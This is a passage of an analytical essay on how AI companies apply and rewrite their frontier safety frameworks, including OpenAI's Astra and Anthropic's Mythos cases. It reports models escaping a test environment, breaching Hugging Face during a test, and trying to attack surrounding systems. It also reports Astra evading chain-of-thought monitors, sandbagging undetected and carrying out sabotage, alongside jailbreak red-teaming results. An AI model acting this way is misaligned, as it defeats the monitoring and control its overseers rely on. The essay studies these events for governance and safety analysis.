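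OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a High cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that its model lacked this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI admitted that a reader could think any model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards when its own staff used it, so the critics' reading was at least a natural one. OpenAI may have meant the narrower requirement all along, but it explained that meaning in a document published with the first model that the broader requirement would have covered. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared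 up any confusion before the release.

Even if its interpretation was correct, OpenAI still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it used substitutes and the judgement of internal experts. Some evidence suggested that the model did have this autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of work. But Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of a set of attack challenges that required many stages of planning. The model also sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions. Long-range autonomy was therefore in the grey zone too.

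OpenAI assumed that the model might have dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that properly. Its safeguards against misuse were ready. However, it monitored internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be enough to show that it had controlled the risks of such use. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed safeguards that it did not yet have.

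Critics would expect this pattern, but it doesn't prove their explanation. OpenAI considered misuse the most immediate danger from the model and had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage its work. A company that sincerely held those views might have made the same choices.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the episode as part of a wider pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The framework's wording could have this effect here only because OpenAI was free to write, interpret and promise to revise it.

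### Applying the safeguards without an answer

The other response to unclear results is to activate safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence more than nine months later that the risk was high.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Google DeepMind's framework has early-warning levels, which a model should reach some time before the threshold. Versions of Gemini 2.5 reached some of these levels in 2025, and the company sped up or added safeguards without concluding that the models had crossed the thresholds.

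The three companies could afford these decisions because their safeguards were ready, or nearly so, and none had to stop selling its model while it built them. Building safeguards also became easier with repetition. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI took the two-stage monitor it had first built to catch dangerous biology conversations in ChatGPT agent and adapted it to cover hacking.

The table compares decisions Anthropic and OpenAI made when the evidence was unclear. When it had safeguards to rely on, OpenAI accepted a heavier burden of proof than its framework required.

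| Model and capability | Decision | Were the required safeguards ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, help for novices seeking weapons | Applied the safeguards | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Applied the safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hacking | Applied the safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Found that the model lacked it | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a junior researcher | Found the model below the threshold but wrote the risk report anyway | Mostly |
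| Claude Opus 4.6, help for state weapons programmes | Found the model below the threshold | No |

In these cases, the companies were cautious when caution was easy, and found that the model was below the relevant capability level when caution would have been difficult. But honest testers could produce much the same table, because the safeguards that don't exist yet are mostly for higher capability levels, which models are less likely to have reached. This explanation fits the long-range autonomy decision less well, because OpenAI had no reliable measure of how far the model was from the relevant level.

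A company that activates safeguards as a precaution doesn't have to settle whether its model is dangerous, but it still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can read that evidence generously too. Before the GPT-5.3-Codex release, OpenAI had red teams attack its hacking monitor. In 1,375 hours, they found six jailbreaks that worked on all the forbidden requests in the test. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours.

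OpenAI decided that these results need not delay the launch. It argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it could still catch people who used them by monitoring accounts. That is a reasonable defence of a system with several layers of safeguards. But the developer also decides how many jailbreaks are too many and how many critical failures a model can have and still count as safe.

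Another drawback of precautionary activation is that the company has less need to learn what its model can do. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. It said this would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases", and that it no longer expected its AI R&D-4 tests to be "load-bearing". This resembles the cost model, where a developer that must clear its model may find it cheapest to build the safeguards and skip the tests.

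Anthropic kept funding long-term studies of practical laboratory skills after it activated ASL-3, when its policy no longer required it to determine how much the model helped novices. It had other reasons to find out, including the approach of the next threshold. It also needed to know how strict its filters should be. If the model gives novices little real help, the filters block legitimate biologists needlessly, but if it helps them a great deal, filters that determined users can sometimes get past may be too weak.

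Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be an important moment for the whole industry, when it could show governments and competitors what its model could do and urge them to act. Instead, it could say only that it had been unable to rule out the danger. It wrote that this uncertainty led to a "weak external case" for action across the industry. A government has little reason to pass a law if it hears that a model may or may not be dangerous and that the developer has already added filters.

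METR's version of the escape clause has the same weakness, because a developer in the grey zone could not honestly tell the authorities that its own work posed an immediate catastrophic risk. A pause might not persuade anyone either, and Karnofsky feared that people would mostly see it as crying wolf.

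## Two dangerous cyber capabilities announced in 2026

When AI companies applied safeguards as a precaution in 2025, the safeguards were ready or nearly so. In August 2026, however, OpenAI's tests suggested that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold, and the company did not yet have all the protection its framework required. It stopped some of its work, strengthened its safeguards and released the model within four weeks. In April, Anthropic had held back a model with similar capabilities, Claude Mythos Preview, although its framework no longer listed cyber operations and the company had already dropped its pause commitment. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the effect of a pause rule from a company's other reasons to be careful.

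### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI was already dealing with two security incidents when it made the finding. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a closed test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The next day it announced that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported.

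OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then deciding case by case what could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI then concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

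On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Between July and September, it had stopped several kinds of work:

| What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Until OpenAI cleared each kind of work | July breach |
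| Some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | July breach |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with much of it still on hold on 18 August | Possible Critical capability |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | New safety and security requirements |

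Other Astra training and tests could continue if they met the new requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It also did smaller training runs to check its safeguards before restarting the large one.

The pause rule deserves only limited credit for this. The two-week training pause followed the breach, and if it began by 21 July, it ended before OpenAI made the Astra finding. The large run that stayed on hold until 28 August was for later versions, so the hold did not directly delay the model OpenAI was about to sell.

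OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how long the finding delayed it, but the delay was at most 27 days, the time from the finding to the release. At the cost model's illustrative $5 million a day, a 27-day delay would cost $135 million. Adding $60 million for safeguards brings the cost of a finding to $195 million, compared with $360 million for the 60-day halt. Thorough testing would then be worthwhile if missing a danger cost the developer more than about $222 million, instead of $387 million. A short halt gives a developer less reason to avoid looking for dangers, although a halt can also be short because the developer has set itself an easy standard.

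### Which safeguards came first

If the rule had brought safeguard work forward, OpenAI should have had much of the protection ready before the finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its earlier posts allow a rough comparison.

| Safeguard | Before the finding | By the release |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse hacking requests | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59% of a set of jailbreaks | Astra refused 91.5% |
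| Automatic checks for misuse | Two-stage monitor, plus detectors that read the model's internal activity | The same approach, with more context for high-risk accounts |
| Special access for vetted defenders | Available through a programme called Daybreak | Limited to a smaller group at first |
| Monitoring of models inside OpenAI | Wider coverage of training and tests after the July breach | Every use of Astra with tools |
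| Isolation of research systems | Tighter after the July breach | Strictest level for all Astra work |
| Monitoring of customers' AI agents for unauthorised actions | No comparable system | Added to most of the ways customers use Astra |

The safeguards against misuse by customers mostly existed already. OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February, which meant it needed such safeguards before each release, and it had strengthened them with every launch. It could therefore improve a working system in August instead of starting from nothing. This is what supporters of pause rules predict, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to build that system. (The refusal scores exaggerate the improvement somewhat, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the jailbreaks to beat earlier models.)

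OpenAI's internal protections were much less advanced. Since at least April 2025, it had promised that a model at the Critical threshold would have safeguards during development as well as before release. Its first High rating in February had given it six months' warning, and Mythos Preview had shown in April how quickly models' hacking skills were improving. Yet on 18 August OpenAI still had "a significant number" of Astra workloads on hold because their systems did not meet the new standard.

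The July breach exposed this gap. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but it was not using them where its own researchers tested the models. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had concerned a similar gap. If OpenAI had accepted its critics' reading of the framework then, it would have needed stronger safeguards for internal use five months before the breach, though nobody can know whether those would have prevented it.

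Preparation for Anthropic's higher safety levels stalled because staff saw no way to meet them in time. Running costs may better explain OpenAI's delay, since it improved its research systems enough to restart its large training run three weeks after the finding. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors, and says the security work has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer that starts monitoring its researchers' models early takes on that expense every day, whereas a partly built filter for biology questions doesn't slow anyone down.

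Suppose that monitoring adds 20 percent to computing costs and that starting it 180 days early would have avoided the whole 27-day delay. Early monitoring would cost less than the $135 million delay only if the monitored work used less than $3.75 million of computing a day (135 ÷ (0.2 × 180)). A developer spending more than that would save money by waiting for a finding before it started monitoring. It could also build the system early and leave it switched off, which would avoid the running costs but leave its models unmonitored until then.

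OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to the first stage of training, which must have begun well before August. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to expand on the limits of its alignment tests, noting that a lack of observed failures does not make a model reliable elsewhere.

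### Deciding that Astra was ready

Astra's safeguards restrict its strongest cyber functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. A wider group of vetted defenders would later get access through a tier called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write code to prove that a software flaw was exploitable, the model did so in 2.4 percent of cases with standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged its limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems.

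OpenAI searched hard for ways around the safeguards, using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) on part of its automated search. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which layer had blocked each request, and they found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria.

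The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. The new system checks an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) for signs of unauthorised behaviour. The system runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks.

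OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient anyway. They relied mainly on Astra's good behaviour and treated monitoring as extra protection. This is defensible, because the evasion appeared mostly when researchers asked for it. But the framework let the company decide when to end its own pause, and the company made that decision while reporting that one of the main safeguards it had expanded was becoming easier to evade.

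### The evidence for a Critical rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after the end of the model's training data. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

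Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to break into widely used software, including a web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

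Irregular, an outside security company, also found large gains, but its results were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hard challenges, the rate rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any of the seven most difficult challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

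A developer that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, and that an independent tester had seen the model fail against the best-protected targets. OpenAI had made a comparable argument in February, when it found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but this time it reached the less convenient conclusion.

It also kept testing after 7 August, though by then it had begun applying the safeguards as a precaution, so developers don't always stop testing once they apply safeguards. The company may have needed the results to design its safeguards and decide who should have full access.

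Stronger outside evidence came three months after the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's design had gone through a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way to break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

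AISI thinks this result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The result fits the second part of the definition better than the first, since the models had to find their own route through a protected network. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The result confirms that Astra had the dangerous ability, but it is not evidence that a member of the public could use it.

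### Why OpenAI slowed down

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said it was applying the framework. The July breach is an obvious alternative explanation, because it gave the company urgent reasons to improve its security regardless of Astra's capabilities.

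OpenAI had begun slowing its research before it announced the finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI had also paused the model that posted to GitHub, and it did so because of the model's behavior, not because a test had placed the model above a threshold.

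The measures that applied only to Astra are better evidence of what the rule added. After the breach, OpenAI required the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. After the finding, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for all work with Astra, including work unrelated to hacking. The Critical threshold probably explains these extra steps and the halt to Astra work that did not meet the new standard. But after such a breach, OpenAI might have treated its next, more capable model more strictly even without a written rule.

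OpenAI also had legal and political reasons. Under California's SB 53, it risked a fine if it declared a model Critical and then ignored its own framework. That risk gave it a reason to follow the framework after such a declaration, but also a reason to avoid declaring a model Critical at all. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. A company that expects new rules may want to show officials that it can regulate itself.

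Finally, the announcement was publicity. OpenAI gave the story to Axios first, and readers learned that its next model might be able to break into some of the world's best-protected software. Publicity may help explain why the company announced a preliminary result within a day instead of waiting for the system card. The breach had also damaged OpenAI's reputation, so it had reason to look careful as well as powerful. Publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped training runs, since stopping them delayed its work and few customers would have noticed.

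### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that Anthropic gave the model to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

AISI tested Mythos Preview that month on an easier simulated network than Zero Energy. It was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

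In June, Anthropic released a safer version for general use, which one of its product leaders called "deliberately more conservative". The public had waited about nine weeks, more than twice the longest delay that OpenAI's finding could have caused. By this measure, Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI, even though it had no applicable threshold.

The two cases are only partly comparable because the companies restricted different activities. Anthropic delayed general access while selected customers used the model, and it did not announce a halt to training. OpenAI interrupted work inside the company, where its framework required protection and where the July breach had begun. A restriction like Anthropic's does little to reduce the risk of a model causing harm while its developer is testing it.

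The Mythos case still suggests that companies can hold models back for reasons other than formal thresholds. Anthropic's staff may have wanted to prevent attacks, or feared blame if criminals used the model. Habits formed under the old policy may also have persisted. Whatever the reason, the company did not need to find that Mythos Preview was below a cyber threshold, so it could describe the model's abilities without triggering a promise to stop.

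### Whether announcing a danger pays

Some people suspected that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview partly to make it look impressive. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" and objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responded to criticism that his video about the model had been alarmist. He was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

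In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had said were much improved: finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

The second claim held up well. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some of the doubts arose because people tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

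The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools.

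Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not "just hype", and that making them widely available would require companies to fix flaws much faster. Anthropic had therefore announced a real danger, but its claims about one of the two skills went beyond the public evidence. It may have exaggerated, or may have judged honestly from evidence that outsiders had not seen.

An accurate announcement can also be good for business. The credits and nine weeks without general sales cost Anthropic money, but the programme also gave large potential customers access to its best model, and several of them then praised it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that leading models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Epoch's review doesn't estimate the value of this publicity, and neither company has said how much business its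 announcement brought in.

In the cost model, publicity does most to encourage thorough testing when the halt is short or the developer has safeguards ready. For a developer without early safeguards that faces a 60-day halt, thorough testing costs less than light testing only if announcing a finding is worth more than about $287 million. That threshold falls to about $122 million if the halt lasts 27 days, and to $42 million for a developer with safeguards ready.

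Commercial demand probably encourages testing for hacking more than for other dangers. The skill that lets a model attack a system also lets a security team find the weakness first, so a developer that finds a dangerous hacking ability has also found something customers want to buy. Few legitimate customers want a model that can help make a biological weapon or sabotage its developer's research. A company that tests thoroughly for cyber capabilities may therefore have much less reason to test thoroughly for these others.

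Publicity can also distort testing. A developer hoping to impress customers will give a model plenty of time, good tools and skilled staff, which is what safety testers want too. But it has less reason to publicise false alarms, or to test the safeguards as thoroughly as the model.

### The findings that nobody announces

The Astra case is at most a partial counterexample to Karnofsky's view that no leading company would stop or slow down significantly because of its own policy. OpenAI did stop valuable work after a finding, but the pause was brief, suitable safeguards were within reach, and the company had a recent breach to worry about. It might behave differently if the next finding required a year-long pause.

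The two announcements are also a biased sample. If a company tests weakly and finds nothing, or decides that a borderline model is below the threshold, it makes no announcement. Critics of pause rules worry most about those cases. More announcements like OpenAI's would not show how many dangerous capabilities companies had missed.

Independent tests of models that developers have rated as less dangerous would help. AISI has already run one, though perhaps without intending to check the developer's rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical, and the model failed every attempt to compromise the network that both Astra models compromised. This result somewhat supports OpenAI's lower rating, although a model could fail on one network and still be dangerous elsewhere. AISI expects to test other companies' leading models.

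## How developers rewrite the rule when it becomes costly

A developer that has found a dangerous capability and has no safeguards ready can avoid a pause by changing the rule, and under a voluntary framework it can do so without outside permission.

The possibility of rewriting the rule weakens a developer's incentive to build safeguards early. In the two-release version of the cost model, building early saves a developer about $46 million compared with waiting for a finding, provided that a finding leads to a halt. If the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would instead rewrite the rule and keep selling the model while it adds safeguards, a finding would cost it $215 million on average, halfway between $360 million with a halt and $70 million without one. The saving from building early then falls to about $13 million. If the chance of a rewrite is above about 70 percent,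 waiting is cheaper.

The possibility of a rewrite also gives the developer less reason to avoid thorough testing. Without early safeguards, thorough testing for a single release costs $43 million more than light testing if a halt is certain, but only about $21 million more if the chance of a rewrite is 50 percent. When staff expect the rule to change, it therefore has less of both the effect supporters hope for and the effect critics fear.

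A company loses some trust when it rewrites a rule, and it probably loses more if it has already found that a model is dangerous, because the change then looks like an excuse for that model. A developer that doubts it can meet a future standard therefore has a reason to change the standard early. But a sincere company would also rather fix a bad rule before it applies, and the first frameworks contained a lot of guesswork about models that did not yet exist, so the timing of a change is poor evidence of motive on its own.

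### Clauses that depend on competitors

A developer can include an escape clause that lets it relax the rule later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer, saying that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

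OpenAI's clause is stricter than Karnofsky's loose paraphrase of the idea because it requires a competitor to have released a dangerous system, not just be close to building one. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the condition about overall risk gives it an incentive to argue that it adds little risk because the danger exists anyway.

That argument can be true of every developer at once. Suppose five companies sell similar models, and an attacker who tries all five succeeds if any one company's safeguards fail. If each company's safeguards have an independent 20 percent chance of failing, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 percent. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be about 59 percent, so each company can truthfully say it adds only about 8 percentage points. Those five contributions add up to about 41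 points, which leaves about 26 points of the total risk that no company counts as its own.

The argument also gets easier to make as competitors' safeguards get weaker. If the other four companies had no safeguards, the attacker would succeed anyway and the fifth would add no risk. A developer with an escape clause therefore has a reason to look for weaknesses in its rivals' safeguards instead of improving its own.

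When OpenAI found in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, it finished the safeguards rather than rely on its escape clause. The delay was at most 27 days. A developer is more tempted to use an escape clause when the alternative is a halt of a year or more.

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic's policy provides the best record of how a framework changes, because each version includes a log of revisions. The latest version as of December 2026 was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

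| Date | What Anthropic relaxed or removed | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance; the sixfold buffer; automatic ASL-3 safeguards for a model able to replicate itself | A threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| March 2025 | A promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
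| May 2025 | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| February 2026 | The unilateral promise to pause | Public safety goals; regular risk reports; some outside review |
| April 2026 | Nothing significant | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
| May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons now requires a model to replace scarce, world-leading experts | The same threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
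| July 2026 | Fewer staff see the unredacted risk reports | A duty to disclose that redactions exist |

Many of these changes have a sensible explanation. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the ability to replicate autonomously, at the level it had first described, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company had learned something about the danger, and the same revision added a threshold for AI research. But a developer that changes its rules whenever its view of a danger changes will also find it easy to change them when they become inconvenient.

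The May 2025 change came closest to a deadline. Anthropic amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before it activated ASL-3. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's control, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a technically skilled employee from stealing the model weights.

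Anthropic gave two reasons. On weapons, it worried mainly that many users would get access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. On automated AI research, it worried that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

Both reasons are coherent, but an employee who leaked the weights could also give many people an unprotected model, so the argument depends on such a leak being unlikely. Anthropic called the amendment minor. Staff had already disagreed about whether the standard covered insiders, so the footnote did resolve a real ambiguity, but Anthropic chose the interpretation that required less work, eight days before it declared the standard met.

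### The rewrite of February 2026

Under earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

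The gap between Anthropic's own commitments and the industry recommendation is wider where the safeguards are harder to achieve, and most of the firm commitments Anthropic kept were ones it had already met. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects will also satisfy the industry recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, the recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's plan for such models includes research projects, monitoring and reports, but no promise to reach that level before continuing.

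Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky's other reasons were that tests could not settle whether models were dangerous, that the higher safety levels were out of reach, and that the threat of a halt put pressure on the company's judgements about risk.

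The policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both promises apply only where a delay would lose Anthropic little ground to competitors. Neither covers its current situation, in which several companies are close together and their safeguards vary.

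Anthropic may still choose to pause outside those cases. In April, it clarified this in response to readers' questions, and its policy now states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

The new policy does limit the argument that a company adds little to the danger. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. If it uses the argument to continue despite high risk across the industry, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. In the example of five companies, it would have to discuss the total risk of 67 percent as well as the 8 percentage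 points it adds.

### The broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz were among the critics who objected that Anthropic had broken a promise people relied on. Such a promise can affect where people work, which company they defend in public and what laws they support, and those decisions are hard to undo once the promise is gone. Governments also relied on such promises, at least indirectly. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, note that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

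Karnofsky had expected some people to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

The text of Anthropic's first policy permitted the change, but that answers only part of the complaint. The policy allowed the company to relax its commitments in an "extreme emergency", but in February 2026 the company described the competitive problem as something that might happen later. It therefore amended the policy under its general power to do so, which did not require an emergency. A reader in 2023 could have known about this power and still reasonably expected the company to use it to improve the tests, not to remove the pause.

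Another reply is that a weaker promise the company means to keep is better than a stronger one that nobody there expects it to keep. This is persuasive as advice about what to publish next, but it does little for people who acted on the stronger promise. It also gives everyone a reason to doubt the two remaining delay promises, since Anthropic could amend those too.

Williams and Freund had a mixed view of the rewrite. It somewhat reduced the public scrutiny that came with the old promise, but it gave outsiders regular reports on how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Legal enforcement also became weaker. Under California's SB 53, a regulator can more easily hold Anthropic to its promise to publish a report than to a safety target it calls a goal.

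### Public goals instead of a pause

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to replace the pressure that came from the pause. The roadmap sets nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and the company publicly grades its progress on them. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier just because it cannot meet it, and hopes this expectation will push it to meet the goals.

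Anthropic met two goals within six weeks of the rewrite. By 2 April, it had launched a set of "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to meet, since a company can launch a project without getting any results from it. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the work itself.

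In February, Anthropic had also set a harder goal, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that did at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It aimed to succeed by 1 January 2027 but had only moderate confidence that it would, because this was a research problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared its findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

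This is the best evidence so far that public goals can lead a developer to do difficult safety work without the threat of a halt. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, and the work built on classifiers and bounties it had developed under the old rule. Anthropic also benefits commercially from better attacks on its own filters, because they show which restrictions it can safely loosen. Expensive goals with no commercial use, such as protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, would test the new approach.

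Anthropic has also begun to set goals for its pace of development. In a Roadmap update of 19 October, it said that policies to stop the release of dangerous models might also need to cover how fast development proceeds. It planned to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Whether risk reports became franker

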